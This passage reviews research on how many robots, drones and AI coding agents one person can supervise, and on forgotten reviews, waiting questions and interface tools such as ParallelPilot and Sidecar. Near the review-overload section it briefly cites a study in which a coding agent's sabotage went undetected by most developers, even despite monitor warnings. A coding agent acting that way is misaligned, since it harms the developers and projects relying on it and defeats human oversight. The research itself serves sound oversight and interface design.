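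Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a robot at random, giving it a goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the robots' unattended runs in actual use, because users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave them short trips when they did not trust them with long ones. The researchers switched to timing how long a robot kept moving after a command, until it stopped or the user gave it another. Anyone who tests a machine without a supervisor is likely to overestimate its neglect time in the same way.

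They could not time interactions directly, because most of the work happens in the user's head, so they calculated interaction time from the other two measurements. If the estimate is sound, it should be the same for all three robots, and it did not differ reliably in the races shown in the table. On a smaller display that made users scroll, the estimate rose by 25% to 46%, and the simplest robot no longer matched the others.

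The estimate treats interaction time as fixed, but interaction time may grow with the number of machines. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots, people kept 4.4 moving instead of 1.6, and the calculated interaction time was about 40% longer. They attribute the increase to extra monitoring and switching. The evidence is mixed. The simplest robots showed the opposite pattern, and people kept the most robots moving when using the planning robots, which had one of the shortest interaction times.

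### Why the real limit is lower

In the example with a limit of five, each machine needs 3 minutes of attention in every 15, so five machines take all the supervisor's time. This works only if they need attention at evenly spaced moments. If two need it at once, one waits, and the supervisor has no spare time to catch up.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The supervisor in the example would be busy 60% of the time with three machines and 80% with four, so by this standard the limit is three.

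The estimate also assumes that the supervisor notices at once when a machine needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell tested what happens when supervisors don't notice at once. Twelve participants, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets at set times. The drones flew their planned routes on their own, but participants had to change the plans after unexpected events and, in most versions, give the commands to arm and fire. Each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

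Cummings and Mitchell divided the time a drone spent waiting for its operator into three parts.

| Part of the waiting time | What the operator was doing | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Working on this drone's problem | 81.5 seconds |
| Queueing | Working on another drone, then turning straight to this one | 35.0 seconds |
| Unnoticed | Nothing, apparently unaware that the drone needed attention | 263.7 seconds |

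The machines' waiting went unnoticed for 63% of the total waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Most of the waiting would therefore have remained even if the operators had made every decision instantly.

To include these delays, Cummings and Mitchell add the queueing and unnoticed time to the interaction time:

machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

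If each machine in the example also waits 1 minute in a queue and 2 minutes unnoticed, the limit falls from 5 to 12/6 + 1 = 3. With data from the harder session, the revised formula lowered the limit by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. The smallest drop, 36%, was with the most automated software, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

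The revised formula counts each minute a machine waits as a minute of the supervisor's work. That is reasonable for a drone that may fly into danger while it waits, but too strict for a machine that can stop safely, because the wait then delays the result without taking any of the supervisor's time. Queueing time also depends on the number of machines, so a figure measured with four drones may not apply to three or eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result only as a more cautious upper limit.

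Only three people used each version of the software, so comparisons between versions are weak. However, a version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes had some of the longest waits in the harder session. Its users apparently spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones.

### The drone nobody went back to

The time a drone waits unnoticed is the closest measured equivalent of a forgotten return, because it runs from the moment a return is due until the operator realises it. During interaction time, the operator has already come back to the drone. During queueing time, the operator is busy elsewhere and comes back as soon as possible.

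In one common case, participants forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling. They knew what they had to do later, and the schedule was on the screen, but they had to remember to look at it. This is much like the case of the crew that forgot to call the tower at the radio beacon.

In another common case, a drone flew into a threat area and the participant did not redirect it. The participant may never have intended to return to that drone at that moment. This was a lapse of monitoring, like the pilots' failure to check their fuel gauges. The experiment does not show how much of the unnoticed time each kind of lapse caused.

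The software also had to infer from mouse clicks whether the operator had noticed a problem. It would count operators as unaware if they saw the problem and thought about it before selecting the drone, but it would miss operators who had forgotten one drone while working on another. The 263.7 seconds could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of forgetting.

Cummings and Mitchell could not separate reorientation from the rest of the interaction time either, because cursor movements do not show when a person has understood the situation. Their data include no measurements that correspond to the 1 minute and 3 minutes in the example.

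### From drones to AI agents

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps while its user does something else. It also has a neglect time, which ends when the agent finishes, goes wrong or needs an answer. Nobody has established how many agents one person can oversee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to find out how many an expert can manage without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and that the number is likely to depend on the goal and the field. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that the human's role changes from giving commands to deciding which agents deserve attention.

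A supervisor spends time checking an agent's work and correcting its mistakes. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that can do each task by hand or with AI, and concludes that AI relieves an overloaded team only if it reduces the total human attention per task. Suppose ten tasks arrive every hour and each takes 7 minutes by hand. One person would have 70 minutes of work an hour, so the backlog would grow. If an AI draft takes 3 minutes to review and one draft in five later needs 10 minutes of rework, the average is 5 minutes per task and the person can keep up. If the rework takes 25 minutes, the average is 8 minutes and the backlog grows faster than it would by hand. A team that leaves customers to deal with the mistakes will count only the 3 minutes of review.

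### When an agent should ask

Unlike the robots in the maze, an agent that lacks information may be able to find it without its supervisor. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one human. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. It may also have work that does not depend on that information.
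- In each period, an agent can search the records or do other work, but not both.
- The human is available in any period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question per period.
- Answers and successful searches are always correct, and agents never act on a guess.
- A central controller makes all the decisions and knows how likely each search is to succeed.
- Delays, searches, notifications and answers each have a cost, and the aim is to minimise the total.

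In one of their examples, an agent handling a purchase has to find out the longest acceptable delivery time. There is a 50% chance that old orders contain it, and the manager is available half the time. If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search the orders first and ask the manager only if it finds nothing, which leaves a 50% chance that the manager has to answer. If the agent still has prices to calculate, it should ask at once. When the manager is available, the agent can calculate prices while the manager answers. Otherwise, it searches the orders and withdraws the question if it finds the answer there. Asking at once raises the chance that the manager has to answer to 75%.

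The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the manager's attention. If the agent with prices to calculate could not withdraw a question, it would do best to search first. It would then ask less often, but the expected total cost would rise from 3.55 to 3.60, where 1 is the cost of one period's delay. The difference is small in this example, but allowing withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting with repeated searches that Wang and colleagues examined. Withdrawing a question leaves the manager one less thing to return to, but it does not undo the interruption from the notification, which still counts in the model's total cost.

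Each answer also delays the other agents. If the human is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until they have an answer, the agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. The best order for two questions can depend on a third task. In another example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably is not. If these are the only tasks, the human should answer A first. If a task C arrives that only the human can resolve, the human should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the human free for C.

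Wang and colleagues turned these ideas into a policy and tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. On average, its cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% lower than under three simple rules, such as always asking. Most of that gain came from weighing each agent's own costs and chances. A policy that did this but ignored the delay to other agents cost only about 1% more. The difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so coordinating the questions matters more with dozens of agents than with four.

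In a further test, language models did the purchasing tasks and a script played the human, so no real person has used the policy. The scripted human never overlooks a question, and answering is no harder after a long time away from the task. The model therefore includes delays from queueing but not from questions going unnoticed, which caused the largest part of the delay in the drone simulation. Wang and colleagues also point out that people often check in for a while and answer several questions together. Agents should then have their questions ready when the person arrives, but the model does not account for this.

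## Forgotten reviews when one person supervises several AI agents

A real supervisor may miss a question, or see it and then forget it, whereas the scripted human in Wang and colleagues' test never overlooks one. The same can happen with finished results and requests for approval. All three are pending reviews, because they wait for the supervisor.

### Four agents and a meeting

In a hypothetical example, a developer starts four coding agents at 10:00 and intends to review each one's output. A small panel on her screen shows the latest few messages from all of them.

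| Time | What happens | What becomes of her intention |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | She asks the agents to fix a login error, add a data export, speed up a search page and clear out a database | She means to review all four results |
| 10:08 | The login agent finishes, and she starts reading its changes | She is carrying out the first review |
| 10:11 | The export agent asks whether to include closed accounts, but she is reading and does not notice | She never forms an intention to answer |
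| 10:14 | The search agent finishes; she sees the message and decides to look at the result after the login changes | She forms an intention, with the message as its cue |
| 10:18 | Progress messages from the database agent push the search agent's message out of the panel | The intention loses its cue |
| 10:20 | She approves the login changes; the database agent immediately asks permission to delete 40 records, and she starts checking them | She begins this review at once |
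| 10:25 | A meeting begins, and she leaves after checking 17 records | The meeting displaces her intention |
| 11:05 | She returns and opens her email | Three reviews are still pending |

She never intended to answer the export agent's question because she didn't know about it. At most, her plan to review everything included it implicitly. She did intend to look at the search results, but the end of the login review was a weak cue to do so, and the database agent's request arrived at that moment, much as a new block of questions immediately followed in Dodhia and Dismukes's experiment. To finish the database review, she has to remember to go back to it and that she had reached record 17.

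If she had taken ten seconds before the meeting to write down what was unfinished, she would probably have listed the database records and perhaps the search page, but she could not have listed the export question. The database request is also the easiest to resume, because its window is still open.

### Waiting for an answer or going ahead

The export agent in the example waits for an answer. By 11:05 it has lost 54 minutes, but it has made no errors and its window still shows the question. A designer could instead let the agent proceed after a set time. If it waited ten minutes and then assumed that closed accounts belong in the file, it would finish at 10:35. If that assumption were right, the developer would come back to a finished export.

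When an agent asks its supervisor a question and goes ahead without an answer, its decision goes unreviewed. If the decision is wrong, she comes back to an export that works but contains data it should not. The question is now a line in a long transcript, and she has no reason to look for it. An unreviewed decision is harder to detect than an unanswered question because, as with a skipped step in a procedure, nothing looks unfinished.

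The better choice depends on what the agent would do without an answer. The developer could correct the export fairly easily, but if the database agent deleted the 40 records after a timeout, she might not be able to recover them. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, waiting reduced capacity least when the software acted unless the operator objected, but that estimate includes only lost time, not wrong decisions.

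### What developers report

Developers who run several agents describe similar lapses. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people from their own research organization at Microsoft, including interns, engineers and managers, before building a tool for supervising coding agents. All were experienced with parallel sessions, which they said made up about 45% of their coding. They mostly started a second agent to fill the time while the first one worked. Eight of the 14 typically ran three sessions at once. One developer could hand out small tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud, but the most anyone else had run was eight.

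Developers sometimes found that an agent had been waiting on a question nobody had answered. One said of such a session, "it's stuck there". Another occasionally missed alerts while absorbed in a different session. According to Long and colleagues, the signals developers most reliably missed were questions and errors, even though these needed immediate attention.

The cues were often poor. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to show every session at a glance, but some then relied on noticing that a spinning icon had stopped, which is easy to overlook because nothing new appears. Participants often missed updates when they turned away from the current task, even briefly.

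The developers also forgot what the work was. After concentrating on one window for a while, one developer could neither remember nor find the instructions given in another. The pilots in Nowinski and colleagues' sample rarely reported this kind of retrospective failure. Developers may be more prone to it because each session has its own instructions, while a pilot's procedures are much the same on every flight. Seven of the 14 developers kept text files of decisions and results, partly for themselves and partly for the next session.

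Sixteen other people, who later tried the tool, answered a survey beforehand about their usual work.

| Difficulty | Participants reporting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing agents' decisions | 15 |
| Overlapping or conflicting edits | 14 |
| Finding it mentally taxing to switch between sessions | 14 |
| Missing changes in an agent's status | 11 |
| Keeping track of sessions running at once | 11 |
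| Recalling what they had already accomplished | 11 |
| Knowing when to intervene | 10 |

These numbers count people rather than occasions, so they cannot show that reconstructing decisions is a bigger problem than missing changes. Someone who missed one question in a month counts the same as someone who missed several a day. Fifteen of the 16 people rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel sessions.

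Besides the 14 who found switching taxing, one of the interviewed developers said that after following several features for a while, a person's brain would be "fried quickly". Nobody measured fatigue or compared these developers with people who use one agent at a time, so it is also unclear how much of the strain comes from the number of agents.

### Too short to leave, too long to watch

Even one agent can be hard to come back to, because its user doesn't know how long it will take. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company, most of whom used agents several times a day. Each person described their two or three most recent waits, which should make the answers more reliable than general impressions. The waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes, but one participant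 said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

Ten of the 12 participants often stayed to watch for mistakes. One caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, but most found the running record of the agent's work too dense to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven reported switching to another work task, and seven reported using their phones or social media. They often spent longer on these activities than they had intended.

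Without an alert, a person who leaves an agent running has to keep checking it. Pu and colleagues argue that this differs from an ordinary interruption because the person has to monitor the agent while doing the new task. One participant missed when an agent finished "all the time" despite watching for it.

### Three reasons for a missing review

A supervisor may forget to review a result, know about it but have no time, or approve it without reading it. Someone who later finds the unreviewed result may mistake either of the last two for forgetting.

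| Reason | The supervisor's situation | What a record of the work might show |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Would have reviewed it but did not think of it | A long wait, although the supervisor had time to spare |
| Too long a queue | Knows about it but has other reviews to do first | A long wait while the supervisor reviews other work |
| Approval without reading | Deals with it but does not examine it | A quick approval with no comment |

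Reminders help only when a supervisor has forgotten a review. They don't help a supervisor who has 30 reviews to do and time for only 20. If the supervisor has approved a result without reading it, a reminder system will count the review as finished.

One reason can also lead to another. A review that spends two hours in a queue has a long retention interval, so the supervisor is more likely to forget it. A supervisor trying to shorten the queue may start approving results without reading them.

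### How long agents wait

Coding agents usually keep timestamped logs, so researchers can measure how long the agents wait for a person. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Half of the waits lasted less than 1.4 minutes, but one in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred more than 13.9 hours.

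*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger set of logs, covering 35,037 sessions with another coding agent over 24 hours. The median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. The pauses include time the agent spent waiting for a tool or another agent.

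The logs record when a developer came back but not why it took so long. A developer who returned after 14 hours had probably gone home, while one who returned after 20 minutes may have spent the time reading the result. The logs can also miss the worst cases, because Zhu and colleagues measure each wait up to the person's next message, which leaves out questions that nobody ever answers. At least half of their sessions contained a single request, and the logs of those sessions cannot show whether anyone read the result.

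If a forgotten question usually waits longer than 20 minutes, forgetting can explain at most roughly a tenth of these 43 developers' waits that ended in a reply. The true share could be far lower. None of these studies measures how often supervisors forget a pending review, and a brief literature search found no other study that does.

Researchers could use the same kind of log to check whether a developer was writing to other agents while one waited, which would help distinguish a busy supervisor from an absent one. To tell whether the developer forgot the review or delayed it deliberately, they would also have to ask, preferably just after the developer returned to the waiting agent.

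### Code changes without a review

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which lets others comment before the change becomes part of the project. GitHub, which hosts such projects, records these reviews. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests.

That figure is due more to the projects than to the agents. The difference between agent-written and human-written pull requests nearly disappears in projects that had both.

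| Recorded review, in projects with both kinds | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI reviewers only | 41% | 35% |
| By at least one person | 30% | 31% |

People took part in reviewing about the same share of agent-written and human-written changes, but about a quarter of their comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A change with no recorded review may still have been read, because a project's owner can accept it without commenting.

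The clearest evidence of overloaded reviewers comes from a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

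Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. It seems unlikely that reviewers read this larger number as closely, though an approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

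None of this is evidence of forgetting. Many of the human reviews were missing because the company had chosen to send many changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, after adjusting for author, month and size. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although that share would not reflect defects nobody had noticed yet.

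Other studies disagree about how closely people examine agents' work. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that accepted pull requests from Codex closed in a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for human ones, and suggests that the reviews may have been superficial. At the company, however, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference. The results may depend on whether the person accepting the change started the agent or is a colleague seeing the work for the first time.

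An experiment gives more direct evidence that people approve code without reading it adequately. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. A reminder to review the code would have done little to help these developers, because they had already accepted it.

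### How far the findings from aviation apply

The developer who put off the search results failed in much the same way as the crews who forgot to change radio frequency and landed without clearance. In both cases, competent people knew what to do, postponed it and had no effective cue to remind them. Laboratory participants fail this way too, so there is no obvious reason to expect people supervising software to be exempt.

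Laboratory experiments on one-off intentions are in one respect a better guide than the airline accidents, because the pilots forgot habitual steps. An agent's question is new each time and can arrive at any moment, so the supervisor has no usual point in their routine for answering it and no checklist that includes it. However, the supervisor is less likely to assume from habit that they have already answered.

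Someone supervising coding agents can consult saved transcripts, which a pilot interrupted during a preflight flow cannot do. Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session by default. A transcript can show where the work stopped, but only if the supervisor remembers to open it. Reading it also takes time. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic of roughly 3,200 words for a single task, which would take an adult about 13 minutes at an average speed of 238 words a minute. This may be one reason 15 of the 16 surveyed developers had difficulty reconstructing decisions despite having logs.

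An interrupted pilot typically returns to the task within minutes, but a supervisor may leave an agent waiting overnight. The activation formula implies that after so long the supervisor would depend almost entirely on cues, though nobody has tested this on developers who return to an agent the next morning.

Flaps stay where the crew left them, but an agent may keep working and other agents may change the same files. The drone and air defence experiments are closer to this situation than the cockpit studies, although an aircraft's new position is easier to display than the reasons for a change to a program.

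Unlike a pilot in a two-person crew, a person who supervises agents alone has no colleague to notice an omission. But most agent work lacks the deadlines of a flight. A crew that forgets the flaps has only until take-off to notice, while forgetting an agent that has stopped to ask a question may delay the work by no more than an afternoon.

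## Interfaces that help supervisors return to their agents

Some developers watch a spinning icon to see when a coding agent stops, but the icon does not show whether the agent has finished, failed or asked a question. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to give developers clearer signals. The tool runs beside the coding agents and tracks them for the supervisor.

### A plan, a record and a board

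The developer first gives the tool a set of tasks. A language model identifies which tasks would change the same file and which need another task's result, then proposes an order for the tasks and an agent for each. If two tasks would edit the same file, for example, the tool recommends doing one after the other. The developer can change the plan, which uses three agents by default.

While the agents work, the tool keeps a record in three layers: the complete log, notes on each agent's decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. Another model condenses the log into the notes and the summary, so nobody has to stop an agent to ask for a recap.

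The summaries appear on a status board, which has a card for each task and columns for tasks that are done, running or next. When an agent asks a question, encounters an error or stays inactive for too long, its card turns yellow, blinks and shows the reason. When an agent reports that it has finished, its card turns green, but the task counts as done only after the developer checks and confirms the result.

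The blinking card prompts the developer to return. The developer then finds their place using the notes and a link that opens the agent's window, where they answer the agent. The plan mainly prevents conflicts between agents, but it also shows what should happen next.

A card keeps its colour until the developer deals with it, so new messages cannot push it out of view. In the earlier example, the developer with four agents would have found both the export agent's question and the finished search page still on the board when she came back from her meeting. The card works like a flight strip that a controller has pushed out of line, except that the software moves the card. It can therefore also remind her of a question she never saw, though she has to be looking at the board to notice it blinking.

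### The ParallelPilot trial

Sixteen developers each worked for 20 minutes with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes without it. Without it, they used Copilot and could open several sessions and keep notes. In each block, they worked on six tickets (written change requests) for a small application. Long and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions and which application the developers used in each.

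| Average per developer | Without | With | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Effort of tracking agents, rated 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, rated 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Feeling in control, rated 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |

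The developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with the tool, and 14 of the 16 preferred it. It is less clear how much of this came from returning to agents sooner, because Long and colleagues tested the plan, record and board only together. In an exploratory analysis, better ratings for planning were associated with gains in tickets completed, while better ratings for monitoring were associated only with feeling more efficient. That suggests the plan accounted for much of the gain, though 16 people are too few to be sure. The main results also don't include how many questions developers missed or how long agents waited, so the evidence for improved noticing comes from the developers' own ratings.

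The comparison was slightly uneven. Participants watched a five-minute video about supervising agents before the block with the tool, which may have helped them. Other features of the trial worked against the tool. Six of the eight developers who used it first said they later applied what they had learned to the block without it, and 14 of the 16 ran out of tickets when they had it. Long and colleagues also tested their own tool on people from their own company, most of them fairly new to running parallel sessions.

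The trial left out much of what a supervisor has to remember. Participants did not have to review code or merge changes, so extra tickets did not add to their reviews as they would at work. Participants also never had to resume work after a meeting or a night's sleep, and Long and colleagues accept that such short blocks may understate how hard it is to recover context.

The developers also felt no more successful at redirecting agents, and nine of them found the results equally easy to verify with and without the tool. A board can show that an agent is waiting without showing whether its approach is right. Some developers felt they knew the work less well with the tool. Two explained that in their usual setup, they had to reconstruct what an agent was doing at every switch, which reinforced their memory of it. Morgan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their copying task, where people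 remembered a pattern better when it was harder to look up.

### Giving the supervisor a reason to stay

Pu and colleagues tried to keep people from leaving the agent in the first place. Their system, Sidecar, adds a second chat beside the main one in the same browser tab. It follows the agent's work, suggests ideas to explore, and lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, such as a formula for the number of dishes at a party. Sidecar cannot change the work, so a user can try half-formed ideas there and send the main agent only the useful ones.

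In the trial, 16 people each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. The typical wait lasted a little over a minute. People spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without it and 7 of 63 with it. The log could not show when someone stayed on the tab but picked up a phone, as one participant described doing.

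Participants also said Sidecar helped them notice gaps in their own instructions. Six discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, when they could stop the agent or prepare a correction. These accounts come from interviews, and nobody counted how many gaps people noticed without Sidecar.

The help also raised the median rating of mental demand from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Participants liked suggestions about their next step, but found it tiring when new ones arrived while they were still considering the last. Some of the extra effort may have come from learning an unfamiliar tool in a short session. Five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

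Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar with one main agent at a time, and its benefit may not carry over to several. A supervisor with three other agents waiting might do better to leave the main one. They suggest a version that would cover several agents and prioritise those that most need attention, but have not tested it. They also tried to predict how long each wait would last, which would have helped people decide whether to leave, but gave up because the predictions were too inaccurate.

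### When the agent loses its place

A supervisor may return to an agent that has also lost its place, which can happen when the agent alternates between several unfinished tasks in the same conversation. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave seven coding agents 200 programming tasks, each divided into stages. In one version, the agent worked through a task's stages without a break. In the other, it worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same project between stages. Each task had its own folder, so the partly written code was still there when the agent returned.

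All seven agents completed fewer tasks when they had to switch. Their completion rates fell by 6 to 15 percentage points, with an average drop of 11.5. Claude Opus 5's rate, for example, fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks. One was supposed to submit a single task but planned to collect its changes from all the folders.

Switching may not explain the whole drop. The sessions with switching were much longer, and an agent may do worse after any long conversation. In these sessions, the fixed allowance for continuing after a timeout also had to cover more work. Chang and colleagues chose the tasks partly from the results of earlier runs, so the average may not apply to programming tasks in general.

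They then tested a remedy on two of the models. Software selected the parts of the conversation that concerned the current task and added short notes on its requirements, progress and remaining work. Completion after switching rose from 31.5% to 47% for one model and from 43% to 48.5% for the other, almost matching uninterrupted work. Most of the gain came from selecting the right history, while the notes added 4.5 and 2 percentage points respectively.

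An agent can also fail to finish a report to its supervisor. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial voice agents with a simulated user who interrupted a spoken report of five items. In 20 cases per agent, the user asked the agent to pause and came back later. In another 20, the user asked a follow-up question.

On average, the agents resumed the report in 74% of cases after a pause but only 49% after a question, although all of them had instructions to resume and all answered the question. He and colleagues suggest that a pause signals more clearly that the report should continue. The user's return also marked the end of the pause, while nothing comparable marked the end of the question. Dodhia and Dismukes found that signaling the end of an interruption greatly helped students return to their work, but an agent may fail to resume for different reasons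 than a person does.

Agents varied widely around these averages. One resumed after every pause and 90% of questions, while another resumed after 5% of pauses and no questions. Resuming did not guarantee a complete report, since one agent resumed after 90% of pauses but left out 43% of the items overall. A supervisor who interrupts a report with a question may therefore never hear the remaining items, and may not know that there were any.

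### A record for an agent and a record for a person

An agent that takes over another's unfinished work depends on whatever record the previous agent left. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had three other agents continue from each point. The new agent always received the task and the partly changed files. In three of the four conditions, it also received a record of the earlier work: the full log, a free-form summary, or notes under fixed headings such as what had changed, which tests had run and what remained uncertain.

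| What the new agent received | Median length of its first prompt | Reduction in steps | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and files only | 7,200 characters | – | – |
| Full log | 87,000 characters | 57–59% | +6.1 to +14.9 points |
| Free-form summary | 9,800 characters | 30–46% | +1.7 to +9.4 points |
| Notes under fixed headings | 10,000 characters | 20–44% | +1.1 to +10.5 points |

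The ranges cover the three agents, and a step is an action by the agent or a response from a tool. Every kind of record saved work, mainly because the new agent did not have to repeat tests or work out why files had changed. The evidence that records help agents solve more tasks is weaker. The full log helped all three agents, but each kind of notes reliably helped only one. Notes can mislead if they omit something important or the new agent trusts them too much, so KC and Budathoki told the agents to check the notes against the files.

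These results don't establish what to show a person. The full log worked best for the agents, but a person would need about an hour to read its 87,000 characters if they were ordinary prose. The notes are short enough to read, but KC and Budathoki tested them only on models. A returning supervisor may need other information, such as which decision is still hers to make or why she rejected an earlier approach.

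ParallelPilot's notes were meant for the developer to consult and for later sessions to reuse. In the trial, developers rated the notes 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.9 for the board. They had little time to forget in twenty minutes, so the notes might be more useful the next morning.

### Design rules

The table marks each rule as tested with agents or inferred from earlier research. "Tested" means that a system that followed the rule did better in a trial, but some of these trials don't show that following the rule caused the improvement.

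| Rule | Basis | Evidence and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a waiting agent with a signal that stays until the supervisor responds | Tested with agents | Part of ParallelPilot; developers rated their own noticing |
| Show the question, with a link to the agent's window | Tested with agents | Part of ParallelPilot; not tested separately |
| Count a result as pending until the supervisor accepts it | Tested with agents | Part of ParallelPilot; the trial included no code review |
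| List the choices an agent made without instructions | Tested with agents | Part of Sidecar; mental demand rose |
| Separate the history of each task if one agent alternates between them | Tested with agents | More tasks completed by the two models in Switch-SWE |
| Hold signals that can wait until the supervisor finishes a step | Inferred from earlier research | People made fewer errors when interruptions came between tasks |
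| Let the supervisor note the next step before leaving | Inferred from earlier research | A four-second pause helped students return |
| After an absence, list what changed instead of replaying it | Inferred from earlier research | Worked in an air defence simulation where the list missed nothing |
| After a question interrupts an agent's report, show the items still unreported | Inferred from earlier research | The voice test showed the failure, but nobody tested this remedy |

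Some of these rules conflict. A card that blinks as soon as an agent has a question may interrupt the supervisor during a review, but delaying the signal leaves the agent idle. One compromise is to change the card's colour at once but wait until the supervisor finishes a step before making it blink, unless the matter is urgent. Software can easily detect the end of some steps, such as when the supervisor approves a change.

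In the earlier example, a board that followed these rules would have shown the developer the export agent's question and the database agent's new request as soon as she approved the login changes. When she left for her meeting at 10:25, it could have listed the three pending reviews and let her note that she had reached record 17.
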